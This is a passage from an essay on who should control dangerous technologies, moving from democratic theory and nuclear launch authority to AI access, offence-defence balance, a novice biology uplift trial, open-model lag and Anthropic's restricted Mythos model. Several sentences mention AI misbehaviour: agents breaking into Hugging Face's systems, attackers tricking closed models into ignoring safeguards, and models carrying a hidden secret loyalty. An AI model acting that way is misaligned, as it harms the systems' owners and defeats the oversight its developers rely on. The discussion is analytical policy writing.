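One of his arguments is a better reason for letting the public decide about schools and taxes than about nuclear weapons. Like Mill, he thinks that rule by others stunts a people's moral development, and he adds that people can learn from their own mistakes. But a country may not survive a nuclear war to learn from it.

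### Delegating power and giving it away

Democracies rely on experts all the time. A city council may ask chemists to keep the water safe even if its members don't understand the chemistry. The council decides how much risk is acceptable, reads the test results and can replace the chemists. Dahl calls this delegation. If the council could no longer judge the chemists' work or dismiss them, it would have given away, or alienated, its authority. Locke's revocable trust is delegation in this sense.

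Citizens can lose authority over a decision without any change in the law. In a passage from his book quoted by Foreign Policy In Focus, Dahl imagines citizens who know too little even to understand on what terms they could safely delegate a decision. They still vote, but the outward forms of democracy then "clothe a de facto regime of guardianship". Dahl thought this had happened with nuclear weapons, and that Americans could hardly regain control over them because they had never had it.

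He had worried about this for decades. In a 1953 essay, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Well-Read Wonk on Democracy & the Bomb* (2016), he wrote that secrecy had given a few people control over enormously important decisions, and that most people would probably not understand atomic energy even without secrecy. If he was right, publishing more documents would help, but citizens would also need people they could trust to interpret them, such as independent scientists or a well-staffed legislature.

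### Being right and being in charge

Dahl doubts that guardians would know best. In *Democratic Authority* (2007), the philosopher David Estlund argues that they would have no right to rule even if they did. He calls the step from "I know best" to "I should rule" the expert/boss fallacy, and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but her right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most citizens have never consented to their government, let alone to a committee of experts.

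In another essay, Estlund grants that if some people know what a society ought to do, there is a strong reason to give them the power to do it. He doesn't consider this reason decisive because, like Rawls, he thinks political power must have a justification acceptable to all reasonable points of view, including mistaken ones, though not to unreasonable ones such as Nazism. Even if the pope knew God's will, he could not rightly use Catholic doctrine to justify coercing atheists.

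In a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan in the online magazine Cato Unbound (2006), Estlund explained why reasonable people might reject even well-qualified experts. Educated people have often differed from others in race, class and sex, and these differences can narrow their moral views. Caplan had corrected for such factors in his research, but Estlund replied that others might have gone unnoticed. The same worry applies to nuclear strategists, because people who choose that career may be unusually comfortable with the risk of war, and many depend on the weapons programme for their jobs.

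Caplan answered in Cato Unbound's *The Bossy Majority* (2006) that majorities also boss people around, and do so without knowing better. He argued that a panel of economists that blocks a tariff mainly stops the majority from bossing consumers. In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), he added that Estlund's test came close to assuming that democracy is right. Estlund agreed in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that a majority is also a boss and needs its own justification.

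Estlund justifies democracy by comparing it to a jury trial. A jailer should not release a prisoner merely because he thinks the jury was wrong. The verdict binds him because the trial was fair and because trials tend to reach the truth more often than chance would. Fairness alone is not enough, since a coin toss is also fair. Estlund thinks that democratic laws bind people, within limits, for the same reasons. He accepts that experts might do better, but argues that democracy does better than chance and is the most accurate method that all reasonable people could accept.

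Caplan's charge of circularity has some merit, because Estlund has to say whose objections count as reasonable, and a supporter of expert rule could call it unreasonable to reject experts with an excellent record. But Estlund does not simply assume that democracy passes his test, since on his account voters' decisions would have no authority if they did no better than a coin flip.

### The case for competent rulers

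The philosopher Jason Brennan also uses juries, but to argue against giving everyone an equal vote. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he imagines jurors who ignore the evidence or convict a defendant because they dislike him. The defendant has a right not to lose his freedom through such a decision. Voters also impose their choices on other people, so Brennan concludes that citizens have a similar right not to be subject to the decisions of an ignorant electorate. He defends epistocracy, or rule by those who know. Mill had proposed a mild form of it that gave educated people extra votes.

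This argument avoids the expert/boss fallacy because Brennan claims only that incompetent people have no right to rule others, not that knowledge gives anyone a right to rule. He also has a partial answer to Estlund's worry about hidden bias. In one of his proposals, everyone votes, takes a short test of political knowledge and reports facts such as income and race. Statisticians then estimate how the same population would have voted if everyone had passed the test.

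The people in power have an obvious reason to write the test in their own favour. Until Congress intervened in 1965, officials in several Southern states used literacy tests to keep Black Americans from voting. A test of facts also cannot measure the judgement about acceptable risk that Dahl thought important. And Brennan's principle hardly supports leaving decisions about nuclear war to one leader, because a president with little preparation and a few minutes to decide looks more like his incompetent jury than a panel of experts.

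In *The China Model* (2015), Daniel Bell defends political meritocracy, in which voters choose local officials but the top leaders rise through examinations and decades of assessed work in government. Such leaders would usually have more experience than a newly elected president. But Dahl's problem of how to remove guardians still applies, because a system that selects able leaders may be unable to restrain them. In 2018, while Xi Jinping was in office, China's legislature abolished the presidency's two-term limit.

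### One person's decision

In the United States, the elected president alone can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). He may ask military advisers for their opinion, but they must then transmit and carry out his order. An earlier edition, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, added that he does not need the agreement of his advisers or Congress. The Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on communications mentions an estimate that about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space help him exercise this power.

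A military aide follows the president with the "football", a case containing what is needed to order a nuclear strike. The president proves his identity with codes on a card, but the system doesn't check whether his order is wise. International Business Times UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?* describes how the subject returned to the news in April 2026, and notes that under American procedure the president needs no general's approval. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but they would have little time to decide whether it was illegal. Dahl quotes a former White House official who said that no president he had served received updates on what was in the football, or could open it himself.

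Elaine Scarry, a professor at Harvard, calls this arrangement "thermonuclear monarchy". As Harvard Magazine explains, she argues that the American constitution put two checks on war. Congress had to declare it, and large numbers of citizens had to be willing to fight it. About 250,000 soldiers deserted from the Confederate army, for example, which helped to end the Civil War. She calls nuclear weapons "out-of-ratio" weapons because they let very few people kill very many. Neither check works on them, because they need no army and leave no time for a debate in Congress.

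Scarry also complains that citizens do not know how often their leaders have come close to using nuclear weapons. She lists nine occasions under Eisenhower, Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon, and says the public learned of eight of them only 30 or 40 years later. She wants presidents to report each year how many times they considered a nuclear option.

She is right about the launch decision, but she blames nuclear weapons for too much. Congress has not formally declared war since the Second World War, but presidents had sent troops into undeclared wars long before that. Congress also had plenty of time to debate the conventional wars in Korea and Vietnam, and could have refused to pay for them. The need for willing soldiers did not stop the government from fighting in Vietnam for years with conscripts.

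### Which conflicts with democracy are unavoidable

Some limits on democratic control come from the weapons themselves and others from how governments plan to use them. The researcher Sterre van Buuren separates the two in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*. She counts a decision as democratic if citizens can control it through elected representatives, through independent organisations such as parties and unions, or by taking part directly.

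The usual defence of a single decision-maker is that enemy missiles could arrive within minutes and kill every leader with authority to respond, and only someone acting alone could decide to retaliate before they land. Van Buuren replies that this applies only to retaliation. In 1985 the United States estimated that it would have two or three days to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first against a Soviet attack on Europe, long enough to consult some members of Congress.

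Even retaliation need not be immediate. Missile submarines should survive an attack and could fire weeks later, and India plans to wait until it has re-established its leadership. But if all the elected leaders died before deciding, unelected officers would have to decide instead. This is one reason an elected leader has to make the decision so fast and alone.

Deterrence creates another problem for voters. Suppose most want their government to threaten retaliation but never carry it out. A candidate who openly agreed would ruin the threat, so every candidate who supports deterrence has to sound willing to fire, and voters can't tell which candidates are bluffing. Secrecy also makes it hard to judge leaders afterwards, since American nuclear documents take an average of 57 years to become public.

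| Conflict with democracy | Source | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| One leader can order a launch | A strategy that demands certain and immediate retaliation | Planning for delayed retaliation and requiring wider approval for first use |
| Voters cannot know whether leaders are bluffing | The belief that a threat works only if leaders seem willing to carry it out | Relying on the arsenal's existence to frighten enemies |
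| The government hides costs, accidents and plans | Mostly strategy and political convenience | Keeping only specific technical details secret |
| Citizens cannot stop a nuclear war once it starts | The weapons' speed and the few people needed to fire them | Disarmament |
| A war could destroy the courts and elections that would hold leaders to account | The weapons' destructive power | Disarmament |
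| Most people whom a war would affect have no vote on it | The weapons' global reach | Disarmament, or a world government |

Van Buuren concludes that nuclear weapons can never be fully compatible with democracy, but that governments could make nuclear policy much more democratic. Each of her proposed changes has a drawback. For example, a country that plans to retaliate weeks after an attack may frighten an enemy less, and nobody can measure how much less, because deterrence depends on what the enemy believes. Governments therefore tend to assume the worst and keep power concentrated.

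*The democratic cost of nuclear weapons* is most open to dispute on the point about global reach. It calculates that if every American and every Russian voted on a nuclear war, only about 6 per cent of humanity would have had a say. But a large country's decisions about interest rates or carbon emissions also affect billions of foreigners. If a decision is undemocratic whenever outsiders bear its consequences, few important decisions by large countries are democratic. A more plausible view is that foreigners have a stronger claim to a say the more a decision can harm them, and a nuclear war could kill them.

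### What the nuclear case supports

Dahl, Scarry and van Buuren all think that nuclear weapons are outside democratic control, but none of them wants each citizen to have a warhead. Scarry says that force becomes civilised only when everyone has a small share of it, and cites the constitutional right to bear arms. This doesn't support giving citizens warheads, because a warhead is much more than a small share. She wants citizens to regain their share by serving as soldiers and electing a Congress that decides on war, and she wants every country to give up its nuclear weapons.

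The democratic complaint about nuclear weapons is that too few people control them and that nobody can hold those few to account in time to stop a launch. Giving citizens their own warheads would not fix this, because it would add a new danger and still leave them no say in whether the president destroyed a city. The remedies that fit the complaint are shared approval for first use, public reporting, and a legislature with enough expertise to question the generals.

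Supporters of restricting AI could use this model of nuclear control, in which a few hold the technology under public supervision and no one else has access. But AI differs from nuclear weapons in several ways, not all of which favour wider access.

The clearest difference between AI and nuclear weapons is that AI has everyday uses. Many private citizens have a use for AI, but they have none for a warhead or plutonium, so the nuclear comparison suits particular dangerous capabilities better than whole general-purpose models. AI's usefulness also makes its guardian more dangerous. A company or government could use a powerful model every day to win lawsuits, draft laws or watch its opponents, which a president can't do with a nuclear missile, and these uses wouldn't provoke the horror that has discouraged leaders from using nuclear weapons since 1945.

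Private ownership makes Estlund's question harder to answer. Lockheed Martin builds missiles for American submarines but has no say in whether to launch them. An AI company usually both builds a model and decides what to do with it. The president can at least say that voters chose him and can replace him, while a chief executive can cite only ownership, expertise or the consent of customers. Customers' consent, like a patient's consent to an operation, does not cover other people the decision might harm. In Dahl's terms, the public has not even delegated this power to the company. A legislature could change that by setting the terms on which companies may hold dangerous capabilities.

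Copying makes an AI model harder to control, no matter who holds it. Inspectors can count missiles and states can guard scarce fissile material, but nobody can be sure how many copies of a model exist after a theft, or recall them after the model is published.

Copying also makes supervision easier. A developer could give a public inspector secure access to a complete copy of a model without losing its own, and the inspector could then check the developer's claims directly. The citizens Dahl wrote about could never do this with nuclear weapons, because no government would give its parliament a second arsenal to test.

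The best justification for letting one person order a nuclear launch is that missiles arrive in minutes. Defending a computer network may sometimes require a decision that fast, but choosing who may use a new AI model rarely does. A developer that has spent months building and testing a model has time to ask a legislature or regulator before deciding who may use it.

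## Comparing the danger from many holders with the danger from a few

A legislature or regulator deciding who may use a new AI model has to compare the danger from many holders with the danger from a few. People who favour restriction tend to imagine a terrorist with a pathogen, while people who favour openness imagine a ruler whom nobody can resist. Both dangers are real, but adding more holders increases the first and reduces the second.

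### Destruction and subjugation

One holder can cause destruction no matter what other people hold. Someone who releases an engineered virus makes people ill even if all their neighbours could have made the same virus. Subjugation depends on holding more than others. A general with the only army in a country can rule it, but if ten other generals had armies of the same size, they could stop him. Locke was thinking of subjugation when he wrote that one man who commands 100,000 is more dangerous than 100,000 separate men.

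Wider access raises the risk of destruction because each new holder might cause it. It can also lower the risk of subjugation by giving more people the means to resist a would-be ruler, but thousands of copies on laptops may be no match for one government data centre.

Hacking can be either kind of danger, depending on whether defenders can act in time. If a hospital with the same model as a criminal gang can fix its weaknesses before the gang finds them, the gang is dangerous only while it has technology the hospital lacks. But if the hospital cannot fix them in time, the gang can do damage whatever technology the hospital has.

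### An example with invented numbers

One way to compare the dangers is to calculate the expected loss from each, which is the average amount a society would lose if the same situation happened many times.

expected loss = number of holders × each holder's chance of misuse × loss per misuse

All the numbers in this example are invented, and the unit of loss is arbitrary. Suppose that ten organisations hold a powerful model. Each has a 1 per cent chance of misusing it in a given year, and a misuse causes a loss of 1,000 because nobody else can resist it. The expected loss for the year is 10 × 0.01 × 1,000, or 100. If ten thousand people hold the model and each is just as likely to misuse it, about 100 will. If the others use their own copies to keep each loss down to 0.5, the expected loss is 50. If their defences are worse and each misuse causes a loss of 5, the expected loss is 500.

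| Holders | Chance of misuse | Expected misuses a year | Loss per misuse | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 5 | 500 |

Wide access is safer only if the loss per misuse falls below 1, a thousandth of what it was with ten holders. Such a drop is plausible for subjugation, since one of ten thousand equally powerful people who tried to seize the government would probably fail. But the loss from destruction would not plausibly fall that far. If an engineered virus causes a loss of 1,000 no matter who else has the model, the expected loss with ten thousand holders is 100,000.

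The few and the many may not be equally likely to misuse the model. If vetting works well and each of the ten has only a 0.1 per cent chance of misusing it, the expected loss from narrow access falls to 10, and wide access is safer only if each misuse under it causes a loss below 0.1. If Howard is right that ruthless people seek out positions of control, each of the ten might have a 5 per cent chance of misusing it. The expected loss from narrow access would then be 500, and wide access would be safer if each misuse caused a loss below 5.

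A regulator who looked only at typical misuse would also badly underestimate the danger, because a few people are both malicious and skilled. Suppose 100 people misuse the model. If all of them are clumsy and each causes 0.5 units of harm, the total is 50. If one of them is instead a trained virologist who causes 1,000, the total rises to about 1,050, nearly all of it from that one person.

Holders may also misuse the model at the same time. If the ten organisations act independently, there is about a 10 per cent chance each year that at least one misuses it, and the others can help to stop it. If all ten answer to one government, there might instead be a 1 per cent chance each year that they all misuse it at once. The expected number of misuses is the same, but in the second case nobody is left to resist. Wide access has a similar weakness if all ten thousand copies contain the same hidden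 flaw or secret loyalty, because defences that can handle 100 attacks spread over a year might fail against 10,000 on one day.

Adding up losses makes sense only if society can recover from each of them. If a single misuse would be final, the comparison should rest on the chance that nobody ever commits it. Suppose each holder has a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilisation. The chance that at least one does so within a century is about 0.1 per cent with ten holders and 63 per cent with ten thousand. Subjugation could also be final, if nobody could ever remove a regime with overwhelming AI. If ten holders each had a 1 per cent chance per year of setting up such a regime, the chance that at least one would do so within ten years would be 63 per cent. Irreversible harm is therefore a reason for caution about both wide and narrow access.

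### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black one through luck rather than care.

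Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that it had needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In that case, Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why. If the government had banned nuclear physics, people would have wondered what it was hiding, and students would eventually have worked out the secret. After the destruction of a few cities, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries, raided homes and executed people who kept the materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build another bomb.

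Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups before they act, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

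A technology can be a black ball without being very easy to use. Bostrom supposes that five semi-skilled people could build one crude nuclear device in a year. Most cities would probably survive that. But if they could instead make a pathogen that kills billions in that time, civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed. The argument applies the multiplication above to billions of people, among whom someone will want to destroy a city, however rare that wish is.

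A few holders can also devastate the world, but for a different reason. Bostrom points out that if only one in a million actors able to launch a nuclear first strike would do so, having a handful of such actors is not very alarming. They become dangerous when ordinary motives push them towards a strike, for instance if each side expects to survive only by attacking first. A regulator choosing a few holders for a dangerous technology should therefore consider the pressures they will face as well as whether they are decent people. AI companies that fear falling behind their rivals, for example, face strong pressures.

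Bostrom writes that general protection against easy mass destruction would require a system of "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", which in some cases would have to be in place before the destructive technology exists. He suggests milder measures against particular dangers, such as background checks in certain laboratories. He also suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a DNA synthesis machine.

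Worldwide surveillance would reduce the danger of destruction but greatly increase the danger of subjugation, since whoever ran it could watch every opponent. Bostrom replies that even people who distrust surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if it were necessary to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. They might, but they would have to judge whether it was necessary before the disaster, largely on the word of governments that wanted the power. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

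### How attack and defence change with resources

Whether ten thousand holders can keep losses small depends on how well they can defend themselves. Scholars of war describe this using the offence-defence balance, which they often define as the ratio of what an attacker must spend to what the defender has spent. If defeating a $1 million defence takes $3 million, the ratio is 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that this ratio can change as both sides get more resources, even if their resources grow at the same rate. In their models of invasions and of cyberattacks, more resources first help the attacker, then the defender.

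Garfinkel and Dafoe's simplest illustration is a country building a wall along its border. Half a wall gives much less than half the protection of a whole one, because invaders can go through the gap. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and in 1940 German forces went around it. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done notably better if both countries had had twice the resources.

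The same reasoning applies to software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender search independently and each find the same share of them. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed.

| Share of the flaws that each side finds | Flaws that only the attacker finds, on average | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | Almost 100% |
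| 50% | 25 | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 9 | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

If AI makes both sides better at finding flaws, the number the attacker can use first grows, then shrinks. But an attacker often needs only one, so the defender is reasonably safe only after finding nearly all of them. A model that takes both sides from finding 10 per cent of flaws to finding 50 per cent would make software more dangerous, while one good enough to reach the last row would make it much safer.

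The defender also has to act on what the model finds. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result matters in practice only if companies invest in defence. Even a diligent company needs time to send fixes to its users. The developers of the Firefox browser, for example, publish security fixes before users receive them, and an attacker can study a fix to learn about the flaw it repairs. In October 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI reported on an experiment with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its report, *Open-weight models*, says that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at about $1,000 each.

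Hugging Face's experience provides some evidence on the other side. When OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, the company used GLM-5.2, an earlier open model, to help defend itself. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article, Papadatos, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Hugging Face has expert staff, so its experience is weak evidence about hospitals.

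In biology, even a big lead may not help the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that their pattern probably does not hold for missile defence, and it may not hold for pathogens either. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) suggests that a very capable protein-prediction model may fail to find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study which suggests that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. One study is thin evidence, but infections spread quickly and vaccines take time to make, which also suggests that attackers have the advantage.

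*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that finding ways to shift the advantage towards defence is more useful than asking which side has it. This is good advice for research funders, but a regulator deciding whether to allow the release of a particular model still needs to know which side it would help on the day of release.

### A laboratory trial with novices

A pathogen that is almost impossible to defend against may still pose little danger if hardly anyone can make it. Much of the case for restriction therefore depends on how much AI helps people without laboratory training. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public experiment on this question.

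The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and assigned them at random to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could use AI, which included the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the companies' safety filters switched off. Everyone worked alone in a well-equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The participants had five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus they made was one that laboratories use to carry genes. They received safety training but no instructions for the tasks, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

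The main measure was whether people completed all three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people completed all three (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of 76 in the other group (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily have produced a difference that small. People with AI did better at growing cells (69 per cent against 55 per cent) and got further through most of the steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times.

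The result is reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but less so than the main figures suggest. The researchers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to succeed. So few did that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds. The pooled estimate is more informative and makes a very large effect unlikely. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, helped pay for the work, but the team registered its main measure in advance and says funders had no authority over the design.

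Participants' feedback may partly explain why AI helped so little. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, probably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching. The models also often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and novices were unlikely to notice these errors. The same models look more impressive outside the laboratory. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models now outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and solving problems in experiments. A novice may be unable to use such advice, but a malicious person with some training could use more of it, and the trial did not test such people.

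The age of the models is a bigger limitation. The newest one that participants could use for more than a few days was GPT-5, which they received in August 2025, about two weeks before the trial ended. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

### How far open models trail

A closed model's dangerous abilities eventually appear in models that anyone can download. Several organisations have measured the delay by finding the most recent closed model that an open model can match and comparing the two release dates.

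Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many tests of general ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, covers only hacking, using 70 short tasks and some longer simulated attacks. One of the attacks requires 32 steps to take over a corporate network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

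| Measurement | What it compares | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, during 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks, with GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks, with GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking index, with GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The hacking figures come from different tests, so they do not show whether the gap has widened since July. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, also found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from four months earlier at hacking, but judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. AISI warns that its result does not predict how soon open models will match the large jump in hacking ability it observed in April in the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI and CAISI later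 tested Kimi K3 together and found that it did better than GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

These numbers may understate the true gap. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones that developers cannot practise on, and estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private testers sometimes run open models through outside companies that may host them badly, which would make the gap look longer than it is.

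However long the exact gap is, downloadable models have overtaken some of the models used in the laboratory trial. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot published in January 2026, scores slightly above OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, all of which Hong and colleagues gave to participants. In April its successor passed GPT-5. The differences are within the margin of error, and the index does not specifically measure ability in biology. Even so, the trial's findings mostly concern a level of general ability that anyone can now download without safety filters.

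### What a few months of delay can achieve

If open models catch up with closed ones within months, a company that keeps its model closed only delays bad actors from getting the same capabilities. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. The delay is most useful when defenders act during it, as some did by finding software flaws through Project Glasswing, which gave them early access to a restricted Anthropic model.

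Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a capability would cause a loss of 100 a year once public. Delaying it by six months prevents a loss of 50, minus the benefits people miss in the meantime. If defenders also use the delay to make permanent repairs that reduce the later loss to 20 a year, it prevents another 80 every year afterwards. Most of the value of a short restriction therefore comes from the repairs defenders make during it.

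While access to a hacking capability is restricted, defenders can repair old software and replace systems that nobody can repair. In biology, a few months would be enough time to require companies that make DNA to check their orders, but not to develop vaccines against pathogens that nobody has designed yet. A restriction on biological capabilities would have to last much longer to be worth having, which means preventing open release as well. The leading open models come from Chinese companies, so an American or European law could not prevent their release without an agreement with China.

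Tom Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concludes that open models have advanced so far that powerful hacking abilities can no longer be reserved for well-meaning users. He is right that restriction will not work permanently. But CAISI found that the strongest closed models were still well ahead, so restricting them could give defenders a useful head start.

Open models may also catch up faster partly by learning from closed ones. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of training their models on millions of Claude's answers. If that is correct, a model that only vetted customers can use would be harder to copy, and open models might take longer to match it than to match one available to the public.

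A short gap also has the advantage of limiting subjugation. A company whose rivals and critics are six months behind will find it hard to impose its will on everyone for long. That advantage would disappear if AI began to improve itself so fast that a six-month lead became decisive.

### Naam's case for many AIs

In *Plural AI*, the computer scientist and science fiction author Ramez Naam (2026) accepts that open models will do some damage but considers concentrated power more dangerous. He was born in Egypt under a dictatorship and grew up hearing family stories about a government that routinely lied. In an interview published on 2 November, he compares AI to the printing press, the internet and the mobile phone, and rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons. He quotes a papal bull of 1501 in which Alexander VI acknowledged that printing could spread useful books but concluded that the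 church had to control the presses because they could also spread evils. Naam thinks the pope was right to fear for the church but not for the world.

His case can be set out as follows.

1. Concentrated power is the greatest danger from AI.
2. Competing AIs stop any one holder from dominating, and people can use them to check one another.
3. Organisations everywhere need capable AI to secure their own systems.
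4. No AI model by itself poses a serious risk of human extinction.
5. AI should therefore be widely available from many competing developers, including those who publish their weights.

Premise 2 supports competition more strongly than it supports open weights. Naam says that several closed developers are much less risky than one, and that open weights add to that protection. The main question is how much they add. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the expected loss from subjugation is 1,000 divided by the number of independent holders, so that the first few rivals bring most of the benefit, and that each holder adds 0.1 to the expected loss from destruction. The total expected loss is then just over 1,000 with either one holder or ten thousand, but only 20 with a hundred. If each holder adds 10 instead, the safest number is ten. The example shows that the safest number of holders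 can lie well between one and everybody, and that it falls as the technology becomes more destructive.

Naam also qualifies premise 3. He expects defenders of software to have the advantage eventually, but he thinks break-ins will get worse in the near term because attackers adapt faster than defenders can deploy new tools. That is a reason to give defenders a new model before everyone else, which publishing the weights on the first day would prevent. He reasonably replies that many current attackers use closed commercial models after tricking them into ignoring their safeguards. Keeping weights closed doesn't prevent all misuse, but only the developer of a closed model can then block the trick and close the attacker's account.

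His comparison with the printing press fits most of what people do with AI. A pamphlet can cause deaths only by persuading people, and others can publish a reply. People can't counter a pathogen by releasing another, so a model that helped people make pathogens would resemble the press much less than one that helped them write.

Naam says that to change his preference, he would have to believe that "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk". This test is very demanding, because it leaves out a person who uses a model as a tool and a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity. A better test would be whether someone could use a model to kill a great many people before others with the same model could stop them. Naam might object that governments would claim to have such evidence whenever they wanted control, as the pope did, so the evidence should come from experiments that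 outsiders can examine. Hong and colleagues' participants spent eight weeks in the laboratory, which is less time than open models now take to catch up with closed ones. Researchers could therefore test a closed model in the same way before an open one matches it, but they would have to prepare beforehand and publish sooner than Hong and colleagues, whose results appeared six months after the trial ended.

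## Who may decide on access: the restricted AI models of 2026

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic had a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and Congress had passed no law on who could use such a model. Over the next few months the company gave it to selected organisations, sold a restricted version of the model's successor to the public, withdrew that successor after a government order and then brought it back. Lazar asks what power is for, how people exercise it and who those people are, and the answers differ at each stage.

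### Project Glasswing

On 7 April, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it did not plan to release its model Claude Mythos Preview to the public. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, could use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source groups.

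Anthropic argued that such models could make cyberattacks more frequent and destructive, and that less careful developers would soon have them too, so defenders needed a head start. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the flaw. The maintainers had repaired both flaws before Anthropic described them.

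On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the project's extension to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. The company chose organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access.

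By then, the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. In December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) gave a larger figure of at least 129,000 verified flaws, which some participants had reported between April and July. Anthropic had not published how serious these were or how many their owners had repaired. The company says that verifying and repairing flaws is now slower than finding them. The figures are good evidence that the model works, but they don't show how much safer the public has become, because users remain exposed to a flaw until it is repaired.

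OpenAI adopted a similar policy. According to the security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026), on 30 April the company restricted its model GPT-5.4-Cyber to defenders whose identity and work it had verified, under a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI had earlier criticised Anthropic for limiting Mythos, according to a TechCrunch headline quoted in the newsletter.

### The public release of Fable 5

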